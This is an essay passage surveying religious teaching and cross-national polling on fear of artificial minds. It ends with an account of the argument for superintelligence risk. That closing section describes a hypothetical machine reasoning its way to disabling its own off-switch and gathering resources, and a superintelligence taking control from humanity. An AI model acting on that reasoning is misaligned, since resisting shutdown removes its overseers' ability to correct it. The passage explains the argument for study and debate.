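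How much protection the doctrine that humans are made in God's image offers against the challenge of machine intelligence depends on what "image" means. In her book *In Our Image* (2002), the theologian and computer scientist Noreen Herzfeld distinguished three traditional readings: human reason, ruling the earth on God's behalf, and relationship with God and other people. A machine that thinks is most threatening to a Christian who locates the image in reason. A Christian who locates it in relationships may find a companion chatbot more troubling than a program that proves theorems.

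The argument from idolatry doesn't mention intelligence at all.

1. Putting anything people have made in God's place is idolatry.
2. People made AI.
3. Therefore anyone who looks to AI for what only God can give is committing idolatry.

The Vatican thinks AI may be more seductive than older idols because it speaks, or seems to, while the statues mocked in a psalm have mouths but can't speak. The Vatican adds that people who worship AI would really be worshipping humanity and would become enslaved to their own work. This danger comes from what the worshippers do and doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is.

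Finally, there is an argument about the limits of human making.

1. Only God can give life.
2. A person who tries to make a living mind claims God's power.
3. Therefore the attempt is presumptuous, and it will fail.

In a well-known saying attributed to Muhammad, God will order the makers of images on the Day of Judgement to bring their creations to life, and they will be unable to. The Vatican quotes a similar passage from the Book of Wisdom, which says that whatever a mortal makes with lawless hands is dead. Taken literally, the argument that people cannot give life to what they make gives them little reason to fear a machine's mind, because it implies that no machine will ever have one. The argument doesn't condemn engineering either, and the Vatican describes technology as part of humanity's collaboration with God in perfecting creation.

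### What the Vatican teaches about thinking

Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, published *Antiqua et nova* in January 2025. Pope Francis approved it, according to the Catholic magazine Commonweal, which describes much of it as a reflection on human nature.

The Vatican's main complaint is that people use the word "intelligence" for two different things. AI researchers use it functionally, so a system counts as intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it produces them. In the Catholic tradition, intelligence belongs to the whole person. Following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, the Vatican distinguishes *intellectus*, an inward grasp of truth, from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. Human intelligence combines them, and it also involves the body, other people, and an attraction to what is true and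 good. People learn by living through an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, while AI learns only from data, including records of such experiences. The Vatican concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but lacks "the ability to think".

Some of the Vatican's claims about AI concern today's machines, and others are meant to be permanent. The Vatican writes that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which allows that a later system might. It also writes that AI is fundamentally confined to a logical and mathematical framework, a limit that would apply to any future system. Its claim about bodies is harder to classify, because a robot with cameras and touch sensors has a body of a kind and can learn from its own encounters with the world. The Vatican could reply that nothing in the robot lives through those encounters, but then its argument depends on the soul again,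 and the comparison of abilities adds little to it.

If a person's worth doesn't depend on ability, a list of abilities that machines lack can't show that machines lack worth. Only the belief that God made humans, and not machines, in his image can do that. A reader who doesn't share this belief gets only a description of what AI could and couldn't do in early 2025, along with many reasons not to confuse a chatbot with a friend.

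The Vatican says that no AI application can genuinely feel empathy, that misrepresenting AI as a person is always wrong, and that children who get used to chatbots may come to treat teachers as dispensers of information. It blames AI practitioners for some of the confusion between AI and people, because they describe their systems in human terms.

The Vatican also teaches that only humans can be morally responsible, because only they act freely and answer to a conscience. By this teaching, the Americans who held a self-driving Tesla about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee were wrong to blame the car. Yet in the same paragraph where the Vatican says that AI systems pursue goals humans gave them, it also says that humans may lose control as the systems become better at learning independently.

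The Vatican's document on AI mentions existential risk only in its passages on war. It says that some researchers' fears for human survival demand "serious attention", but calls misuse by malicious people the more immediate and pressing concern. When a Quinnipiac poll made Americans choose between the two dangers, most also put misuse first.

### Leo XIV on machines and the people who make them

Leo XIV succeeded Francis in May 2025 and devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, to AI a year later. An encyclical, a formal papal letter, carries more authority than a note from two Vatican departments. In it, Leo called for strong regulation and a slowdown of AI, Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*. Leo presented the encyclical in person alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

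The pope has kept his predecessor's doctrine. "Machines are tools, not persons," he told AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, in the English version quoted by Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. Quoting his encyclical, he said that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from within what love, work or friendship mean. In terms of mind perception, he denies that they have any experience.

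In the same speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. His reason was practical, and an atheist could accept it. Treating an AI system as a legal person could obscure the responsibility of the humans behind it, and people it had harmed would have to confront a faceless entity. Arguing that AI systems lack souls wouldn't settle the matter, because companies have legal personality without being thought to have souls.

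Most of the dangers Pope Leo XIV sees in AI come from people. In September, *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (Leo XIV, 2026) began with hopes for medicine, food and energy, then listed surveillance, manipulation, discrimination, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. According to *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026), he had told Catholic legislators a month earlier that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family.

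But Pope Leo XIV also takes seriously the possibility of machines escaping control. President Donald Trump had called worries about AI going rogue a hoax. Asked about catastrophic risks on a flight home from France on 28 September, Leo said experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that people couldn't pretend nothing would happen. He added that he wasn't in a panic, and Winfield quotes him as saying, "I sleep at night." In the October speech, he said a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. Mint's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, co-sponsored the meeting where he gave that speech.

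The pope thinks that AI has no inner life and that it might become dangerous on its own. These beliefs are compatible, but the word "tool" fits the second one badly because ordinary tools don't act on their own. A Catholic who hears only that machines are tools may conclude that nothing can go wrong unless somebody misuses them.

### Protestant statements

Protestants have no central authority, and their statements bind nobody outside the body that adopts them. In April 2019, the Southern Baptists' public policy agency published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. It says that God gave every human equal worth by creating them in his image, and that people should not assign any technology human identity, worth or moral agency.

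In the statement's last article, on the future, the signatories say they expect AI to surpass many human abilities in ways nobody can yet imagine. They say they don't fear this, because nothing humans make can defeat God's plan or replace humans as bearers of his image. This is a coherent response to the symbolic threat, but whether it also answers existential risk depends on what God's plan allows. Christians who believe in providence have never taken it to mean that disasters won't happen.

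At their annual meeting in June 2023, the Southern Baptists adopted a resolution on AI. They urged believers to approach the technology with hope grounded in Christian teaching about the end of history, without embracing it uncritically or rejecting it out of fear. They also asked leaders in government, industry and the churches to develop and regulate AI with great care.

In May 2025, the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez brought superintelligence more directly into evangelical politics with an open letter to Trump. They welcomed progress in AI but warned against machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. They were worried about autonomy, which also raised perceived harm in the Corion experiments.

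Protestant theologians differ on what separates humans from machines. Anne Foerst, a Lutheran, worked in the 1990s at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory that built the robot Kismet. In *God in the Machine* (2004), she treated the image of God as a promise of relationship that God makes to humans, rather than a quality they possess. If she is right, a robot's lack of certain qualities can't prove that it must always remain outside the community of persons. Her position starts from the same verse of Genesis as the Southern Baptists' and takes seriously the idea that worth doesn't depend on ability.

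### Jewish and Islamic writing

Jewish legal scholars have a precedent for artificial people in the golem. In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Zvi Hirsch Ashkenazi ruled that a golem couldn't be one of the ten men needed for communal prayer. He cited a rabbi in the Talmud who returned an artificial man to dust. Ashkenazi reasoned that this wasn't murder, and that the rabbi would hardly have destroyed the creature if it could have helped to make up a quorum.

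In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, a ruling that the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved in 2019, Rabbi Daniel Nevins asked whether a Jew is liable if a machine works for him on the Sabbath, whether a robot can perform a religious duty, and whether an autonomous system may make decisions about life and death. He held people responsible for what machines do. Discussions of this kind are about who must do what and who is responsible for it, and a scholar can get quite far without deciding whether a machine is conscious.

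Islamic writers often begin with the soul, about which the Quran says humans have been given only a little knowledge. A Muslim may conclude from this that engineers can't produce something they don't understand, or that nobody can say where God will or won't place a soul. The Quran also describes Jesus shaping a bird from clay and breathing life into it, but he does so with God's permission, so the story confirms that only God can grant the power to give life.

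Much recent Muslim scholarship concerns how people should use AI. *Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence* (2022), by Amana Raquib and colleagues, evaluates the technology by its effect on people's character and by the purposes jurists traditionally find in Islamic law, such as protecting life, intellect, family and property. A scholar using this approach can lead to condemning an app that seems harmless but makes its users vain, and to approving a powerful one. Sunni Islam has no equivalent of the pope, so a survey of such writing shows which arguments scholars find persuasive but can't establish a single Islamic position.

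### Buddhist openness to machine minds

The Catholic argument relies heavily on the soul, which has no counterpart in most Buddhist thought. Buddhists traditionally deny that humans have a permanent self and describe a person as a changing stream of physical and mental events, so lacking an immortal soul doesn't by itself rule out personhood for a machine. The machine may still lack consciousness, which in many Buddhist accounts continues from one life to the next and doesn't arise from matter alone.

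In conversations with scientists published as *Gentle Bridges* (1992), the Dalai Lama wouldn't rule out that a stream of consciousness could enter a computer if the machine's physical basis became suitable. A Tibetan Buddhist can therefore accept sentient machines without believing that programmers create sentience. This reasoning resembles Turing's reply about souls, except that it doesn't involve God.

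Masahiro Mori, who proposed the uncanny valley, wrote in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974) that robots have buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. He believed that everything has it, even rocks, so the claim does not give robots a special status. It does undermine the idea that humans stand above machines as their masters.

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor and colleagues proposed care as a measure of intelligence. They consider an agent more intelligent the wider the range of suffering it can try to relieve, and their ideal is the bodhisattva, who vows to help all sentient beings. By this standard, a superintelligence without concern for others would be a poor kind of intelligence. The proposal is a recommendation about how to define intelligence and what to build, and it gives no assurance that a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything would care about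 anyone.

### Demons and the Antichrist

In 2014 Elon Musk used "we are summoning the demon" as a metaphor for losing control of AI, but some Christian writers claim that people are literally summoning demons through AI.

The English novelist Paul Kingsnorth, a convert to Orthodox Christianity, asked in his essay *The Universal* (2023) whether the builders of AI are making a body for a spiritual power that already exists. He noticed that technologists often talk as if they were ushering something in, and he considered several names for it, including Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect before the end of the world. The American writer Rod Dreher, also Orthodox, suggests in *Living in Wonder* (2024) that demons could communicate with people through AI, much as he believes they do through Ouija boards.

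A Christian can accept these claims and still hold that a machine is dead matter, though the two views seem to conflict. Paul took a similar position on idols in his first letter to the Corinthians, where he wrote that an idol is nothing but that people who sacrifice to idols are sacrificing to demons. Kingsnorth and Dreher can likewise grant that a computer has no mind while fearing the mind behind it. In Christian tradition, demons have no bodies but have great intelligence and will, so Kingsnorth and Dreher are attributing to AI the autonomy that other Christians say it can't have.

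Nothing a chatbot did could count against the theory that it is a deceiver, because a deceiver would also be helpful and kind. Proponents instead base the theory on how the technology feels to them and on the Book of Revelation, in which an image of a beast gains the power to speak. The Vatican refers to the same verse when it writes of AI's apparent speech, but it does so to warn against idolatry and doesn't identify AI with the beast.

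The investor Peter Thiel invokes the Antichrist to criticize people who warn about AI. In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he argued that the Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering regulation and safety. A believer who accepted this reading would resist a world authority that tried to control AI, whereas Kingsnorth's reading would lead them to resist the machines themselves.

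No major pollster seems to have asked how many people think AI is demonic. The nearest figure comes from a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, in which 39% of American adults said humanity is living in the end times. That shows a large potential audience for claims that AI is demonic. But Pew didn't mention AI in the question, and many of these people may give no thought to it.

### Salvation by machine

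Other writers have looked to machines for what Christians hope to receive from God. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci studied popular books by researchers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found that they share the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world.

In the ancient texts, believers feel alienated in a world where good struggles with evil. God is about to intervene and establish a new kingdom, where the faithful will live in glorified bodies. In the books Geraci read, the struggle is between mind and the limits of biology, and rapid progress in computing is about to create a new world where people will escape death by copying their minds into machines. Geraci also argued that these promises were useful because they brought robotics public attention and prestige.

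The parallel is close in places. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer of self-driving cars, made it explicit when he founded a church called Way of the Future to worship a godhead based on AI. The church attracted few people and had closed by 2021, though he later announced its revival, so it is weak evidence about technologists in general.

Kurzweil had already rejected the comparison to religion in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he wrote that his expectations came from understanding technological trends and not from faith. He has a point, since a forecast about computing power can turn out wrong by a certain date, while the believer's God can postpone the end indefinitely. But a forecaster's hopes can still influence which trends he chooses to graph, even if he graphs them honestly. Geraci's evidence is about how the stories are structured and what they do for the people who tell them,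 so it doesn't settle whether any of the predictions are true. A few famous popular writers also may not represent the engineers who read them.

The Vatican makes a related claim, that people who drift away from God may turn to AI for meaning. It considers this a temptation for the public as well as for futurists.

### Are religious people more afraid of AI?

Official documents show what religious leaders teach. Believers may not have read them, and their worries about AI may have more to do with their jobs or politics.

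The evidence about believers themselves is limited and mixed. Jarosław Kozak and Stanisław Fel (2024) surveyed 1,088 university students and found that the more religious ones reported more fear and anger towards AI, while the less religious were more positive. Students aren't typical of the public, and comparing group averages doesn't separate the effect of religion from that of politics or upbringing. A simple comparison of American adults would have the same problem. Older Americans are on average more religious than younger ones, and for years they were also more concerned about AI, so religion could appear to cause worry that is actually related to age. To isolate religion, researchers would have to compare religious and non-religious people of similar age, sex, education and politics, and report the remaining difference.

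Faith may also make people more open to AI. Across eight experiments with 2,462 participants, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright (2023) found that people who had been led to think about God were more willing to consider recommendations from AI. They proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them how fallible humans are. Studies in which a brief reminder of religion changes behaviour have often failed to replicate, so this result needs independent confirmation. People who accept a program's advice about films or investments may also still be uneasy about an artificial mind.

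People are much less willing to accept AI in religious life itself. In Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults, 73% said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. The reaction isn't purely religious, since the sample included people with no religion and 66% also wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Wagman's students similarly objected most to computers as counsellors.

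Joshua Conrad Jackson, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues (2023) surveyed visitors to a Buddhist temple in Kyoto that had introduced a robot preacher, and randomly assigned people at a Taoist temple to hear a sermon from a robot or a human. In both places, people found robot preachers less credible than human ones, and those who had heard a robot showed less religious commitment. A further online experiment suggested that this was partly because people saw less agency and subjective experience in the robot. The Kyoto visitors found the robot less credible even though thinkers in their tradition are unusually willing to grant machines the potential for enlightenment.

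## Is the fear of artificial minds mainly Western?

South Koreans and Chinese people seem less worried about AI than Americans, which fits the claim by journalists and some scholars that East Asians welcome artificial minds while Westerners fear them. The claim is much weaker for Japan, even though its proponents apply it to the Japanese above all. Japanese people are about as concerned about AI as Germans are, and studies have not reliably found that they like robots more than Americans or Europeans do.

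### Why Japan might be different

The usual explanation is religious. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots, Algorithms* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) points out that in Shinto, divinity lives in seas, mountains and flowers, and that more than 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices. Many Buddhists also believe that nonhuman things have the potential for enlightenment. Someone raised with these ideas may see a machine as belonging in the world, or even, as techno-animists do, as having a spirit.

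Medieval Christians, by contrast, ranked everything from rocks up through plants, animals and humans to God. Yam and colleagues think that Westerners who have inherited this sense of rank see a clever machine as an outsider competing for their place, and so as both a realistic and a symbolic threat. Few Westerners now believe in the medieval ranking, but they argue that ways of thinking can outlast their causes. They cite research finding that Chinese people from rice-growing regions still think differently from those from wheat-growing regions.

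Popular culture may also play a part. Japanese children grow up with Astro Boy, a heroic android from a 1950s comic, and Doraemon, a robotic cat who lives with a family and helps their son, whereas Americans have *The Terminator*. The Japanese government has promoted robots as helpers for an ageing population. People in East Asia may also meet more robots, since South Korea, Singapore and Japan have the most industrial robots per worker.

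The remaining explanations are economic optimism and trust in government. People whose incomes rose as new technology arrived may expect AI to make them richer too, and people who trust their government may expect it to deal with the dangers. Economic optimism is a much better explanation for China and India than for Japan, whose economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s.

Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of the mechanisms they propose are untested. The religious explanation also relies on a selective reading of Japanese tradition. In one medieval Japanese tale, discarded household tools come to life and take revenge on humans before converting to Buddhism. People who believe an object has a spirit have reason to fear it as well as to care for it.

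Japanese popular culture isn't uniformly friendly to robots. Osamu Tezuka drew a robot revolt in his comic *Metropolis* (1949) before he created Astro Boy, whose own maker rejects him and sells him to a circus. Western audiences have also long had lovable robots, such as R2-D2.

### Early comparisons of attitudes to robots

When psychologists began comparing countries in the 2000s, several found no special warmth towards robots in Japan. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey in which 467 people in seven countries answered the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale. The scale's 14 statements cover unease about interacting with robots, their influence on society, and emotions in those interactions. Some are about jobs that involve robots, but others come close to fear of an artificial mind, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions."

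The American participants were the most positive about robots and the Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese were less positive than their reputation suggested. Bartneck and colleagues thought that people who see robots more often may learn more about their limitations. But they recruited about half of the participants through online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. An American who joins such a group is probably unusually fond of robots, so the survey can't show how Americans in general compare with the Japanese.

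In a 2009 paper on whether Japan really has "robot mania", Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at an American and a Japanese university using questionnaires and an implicit association test. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. If someone is faster when robots share a key with weapons than when humans do, researchers infer that the person associates weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. Staff at both universities showed this association, and it was only slightly stronger among the Americans. Both groups also said they preferred humans to robots, although the Japanese had more experience of robots.

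Other studies did find a difference. Yam and colleagues describe an experiment in which German participants liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did, and another study in which Spanish parents were more negative about robot teachers than Korean and Japanese parents were. But they also cite a study in which Japanese and European participants reported similar attitudes to robots and similar levels of fear. The Japanese participants had seen more robots on television and in comics than the Europeans had, but had met fewer in person.

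Many of these samples were small, and students, university staff and robot fans may not be typical of their countries. The studies still make it unlikely that the Japanese have the strong and general love of robots that newspapers described, though they can't show that the Japanese and Americans feel the same.

### Would you befriend a chatbot?

PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* describes a more careful comparison by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine. They began with 675 students of East Asian or European descent at a Canadian university, who each read a text conversation after which one participant felt emotionally connected to the other. They told some students that the conversation partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person.

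Both groups found the chatbot version more unnerving, but the difference was larger among students of European descent (d = 0.99) than among those of East Asian descent (d = 0.62). The researchers then repeated the study with 360 Americans, 310 people in Japan and 314 in China. The Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger, while the Americans expected the opposite. The Chinese participants also approved of someone bonding with a chatbot almost as much as with a person, whereas the Americans clearly preferred a person.

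The Japanese results were mixed. Japanese participants were keener than Americans to talk to a chatbot, compared with how they felt about talking to people. When they read about somebody else bonding with one, however, they reported feeling more unnerved than the Americans did. This might look like a greater fear of chatbots, but the Japanese were also more unnerved by the conversation between two humans. The right comparison is how much the chatbot adds to the unease in each country:

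extra unease in Japan = (chatbot − human in Japan) − (chatbot − human in the US)

This was close to zero, so the Japanese participants were about as disturbed as the Americans by their partner being a machine.

Folk and colleagues attribute the differences they did find to anthropomorphism. Among the students, their general measure of anthropomorphism did not explain why those of East Asian descent looked forward more to talking to a chatbot. Answers to a single question about whether the average robot has consciousness explained only about 11% of the gap (0.06 of 0.55 points), and the researchers picked that question after seeing the data. They then developed a new scale of anthropomorphism and registered their prediction in advance. Chinese and Japanese participants scored higher on the new scale than Americans, which explained part of the difference in expected enjoyment. PsyPost notes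 that exposure to technology didn't fully account for the differences.

These results give the religious explanation limited support. The Chinese and Japanese participants held more animistic beliefs than the Americans, but the two groups of students in Canada did not differ in animism. The Chinese participants also scored higher than the Japanese on animism and anthropomorphism, so Shinto can't be the main cause.

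Folk and colleagues found that people who see more mind in technology also look forward more to talking to it. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people found machines eerier when they appeared to feel. But Folk and colleagues did not vary how conscious a chatbot seemed, and enjoying chatbots may lead people to see a mind in them. People may also want a companion that seems to understand them, even if they would find the same quality eerie in a computer at work.

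Many participants also misremembered whether the conversation partner was a chatbot or a human. The researchers excluded them, which removed about 10% of the Americans, 29% of the Japanese and 34% of the Chinese. The main differences between countries remained when these participants were included. But nobody in either study talked to a chatbot, and a friendly chatbot is very different from a machine that outperforms humans and ignores their instructions.

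### Control or connection

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Xiao Ge and colleagues asked about people's hopes for AI instead of their fears. They predicted that people with an independent model of the self, who see themselves as separate individuals acting on their surroundings, would want to control AI. They expected people with an interdependent model, who see their surroundings as acting on them too, to want to feel connected to AI and to accept more influence from it.

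In one set of surveys, Chinese participants cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about connecting with it. They were also more willing to have an AI that could influence them. African American participants resembled the Chinese in some ways and the European Americans in others, so at least part of the difference exists within the United States.

In the Corion experiments, an autonomous assistant made Americans expect more harm from AI. The effect could be smaller in China if the people who find autonomy threatening are the ones who want control. This is a guess, because someone who wants a warm relationship with an AI could still be alarmed if it acted against their wishes.

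### What the international polls find

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys from the first half of 2025 that asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The last column of the table leaves out people who chose the middle answer or gave none, and shows what percentage of the rest were mainly concerned.

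| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Concerned, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 83 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 | 83 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 10 | 65 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 | 63 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 | 64 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 55 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 54 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 42 |

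The Japanese and German answers are almost identical. Sweden, where 31% were more concerned, is also closer to Japan than to the United States. Italy, Australia and Greece are near the American figure, and so is Brazil. There is therefore no single Western attitude to compare with an Eastern one.

South Korea has the lowest concern of all 25 countries. The religious explanation does not easily explain this, because Shinto is not a Korean religion and South Korea has more Christians than Buddhists.

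Trust in regulation is a better explanation. Pew also asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between this trust and the share who were more concerned than excited is about −0.5, so trust statistically accounts for about a quarter of the differences in concern. In India, 89% trusted their country to regulate AI and 19% were more concerned than excited. In Greece, the figures were 22% and 47%. But trust can't explain the gap between Japan and the United States, because slightly fewer Japanese (41%) than Americans (44%) trusted their own country to regulate AI. Trust may also be partly a result of enthusiasm for AI.

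Pew did not survey China. The best comparison that includes it may be the World Risk Poll of 2019, in which Gallup asked people in 142 countries about machines or robots that can think and make decisions. Only 9% of people in China expected such machines to do mostly harm over the next 20 years, compared with 47% in North America and 49% in Latin America. This question comes closer than Pew's to measuring fear of an artificial mind, though Gallup asked it three years before ChatGPT was released.

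In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and to feel excited about products that use it. Across all the countries, almost as many people said AI made them excited as nervous, and many felt both. In the 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks.

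### Why country averages mislead

Pew's results for Brazil and Ipsos's results for Latin America seem to conflict. Pew found Brazilians about as concerned as Americans, yet Ipsos places Latin America on the optimistic side of its divide. The different questions may explain some of this, since a person can expect a product to be useful and still dislike having more AI in daily life. Differences in the samples probably matter too. Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face, while Ipsos recruits mostly online, and in many poorer countries its respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than the population. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the countries surveyed, and that people who were online less often were more concerned in many countries. An online sample would therefore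 tend to make those poorer countries look more optimistic than they are.

Face-to-face surveys have a different problem in places where many people don't know what AI is. In India, 35% had heard nothing about it and another 19% didn't say whether they had, so low concern there does not mean that most Indians have considered artificial minds and approved of them. Counting only people who answered the main question raises the share who were mainly concerned from 19% to 26%, close to Japan's.

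People in different countries also use answer scales differently. In a 1995 study of students, Chuansheng Chen and colleagues found that those in Japan and Taiwan chose the middle of a scale more often than Americans, who more often chose the ends. Pew's "equally concerned and excited" is a middle answer, and 55% of the Japanese and 61% of South Koreans chose it. If some of them did so out of habit, the low concern in both countries partly reflects how people there answer surveys. The table's last column, which covers only people who took a side, is a rough check on this. Nearly two-thirds of the Japanese in that group were mainly concerned, which is still well below the share in the United States.

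How people take a survey may also affect their answers. Poushter and colleagues used telephone interviews in Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, but nearly all the Americans answered online. People sometimes give gloomier answers when they don't have an interviewer to be polite to. This can't fully explain American concern, because Italians gave almost the same answers by telephone.

Concern also varies widely within countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is larger than the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea. Older people were more concerned in most countries, which makes Japan's low figure more striking, since Japan has one of the world's oldest populations.

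The main limitation of these polls is that their questions are mostly about uses and products. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, describes Southeast Asian countries as among the most optimistic about AI and reports that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. But someone who fears losing their job to AI would also expect profound change. Europeans can also sound positive when asked about usefulness. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, about six in ten had a positive view of robots and AI at work.

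### Which differences survive

Neither sampling error nor a habit of choosing middle answers easily explains such a large difference between Americans and South Koreans. Even among people who took a side, 83% of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 42% of South Koreans.

The difference between Americans and Chinese people is also fairly well established, because it appears in surveys and experiments with very different methods. Its size is harder to judge, because the Chinese government promotes AI as a national goal, so some people may hesitate to criticise it to a stranger. None of this research shows how Chinese people would feel about a superintelligence, as opposed to a helpful product or a friendly chatbot.

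The evidence still supports the claim that people in Japan are less concerned than Americans about AI in daily life, and perhaps more willing to talk to a chatbot. Neither difference amounts to an unusual love of artificial minds. People can live with a machine without thinking it belongs in every role. Temple visitors in Kyoto, for example, found a robot preacher less credible than a human one.

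Countries differ more in how strongly people worry than in whether they worry at all. The share of people who were either mainly concerned or equally concerned and excited was 88% in the United States, 83% in Japan and 77% in South Korea. No more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any of the 25 countries.

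## Are warnings about superintelligence a projection of this fear?

Some critics think people who warn about superintelligence have imagined a machine with their own worst traits, or fear it the way people fear strangers. Even if the critics are right about where the warnings come from, to answer the argument for those warnings they would still have to show that one of its steps fails.

### The argument for the risk

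The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument's two central ideas in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave its bleakest version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A system can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. Developers don't know how to ensure that a very capable system ends up with the goals they intended.
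3. Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better with more resources, and if nobody can switch it off or alter it.
4. A system much more capable than people could get these things even if people tried to stop it.
5. Therefore a superintelligence built with today's methods would probably take control from humanity, and might kill everyone.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A system could apply that skill to curing diseases or to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a superintelligence is to have a dangerous goal.

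Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers learn little from training an AI system about what it will want once it is far more powerful. They compare training to evolution, in an argument that the economist Robin Hanson summarises in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Natural selection favoured people who ate well and had children, yet people went on to invent sucralose and contraception, which nobody could easily have predicted from the selection process.

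Bostrom's other idea, instrumental convergence, is that some aims help with nearly any goal. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and gathering resources. Imagine a machine whose only goal is to finish a long calculation. It has a 99% chance of finishing if it stays on and no chance if someone switches it off, and there is a 5% chance that someone will.

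chance of finishing if it leaves the switch alone = 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 94%

chance of finishing if it disables the switch = 99%

The machine has a reason to disable the switch even though it doesn't value its own survival. It would lose that reason if the attempt were likely to fail and provoke a shutdown, or if engineers had managed to give it a goal that included obeying them. A smaller goal doesn't necessarily help. Bostrom describes a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips and then keeps gathering resources to check its count, because its goal includes no penalty for checking.

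The probability of disaster is the product of the probabilities of the separate steps:

P(disaster) = P(wrong goal) × P(seeks control, given a wrong goal) × P(succeeds, given that it seeks control)

Someone who puts each of these at 50% arrives at 12.5%, and someone who puts each at 90% arrives at about 73%. Two people can therefore agree on how the argument works and still disagree widely about the danger.

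Philosophers have also questioned the two central ideas. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examines four objections, including one from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and change its goals to match. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp moral facts or be motivated by them. Another objection is that people rarely pursue one final goal consistently, so it isn't obvious that an advanced machine would.

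### What the machine would have to be like

None of these steps requires malice. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would cooperate with people as long as that produced more digits, and destroy them if it expected destroying them to produce more.

The warnings don't depend on AI being conscious either. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) accepts that a sentient AI determined to destroy humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. In *Learning to Want*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. In the terms psychologists use for mind perception, their argument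 requires a machine to have a great deal of agency, but doesn't require it to have experience. The dispute is then about behaviour, which researchers can observe.

To be dangerous, a machine must have goals that differ from what people want, but those goals needn't be alien. A system with a human desire for wealth or admiration could be just as dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares do predict "strange and alien preferences", but this matters more for their separate claim that a future run by such machines would contain little of value. Someone could reject that claim and still think the machines would kill us.

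### Pinker and LeCun on dominance

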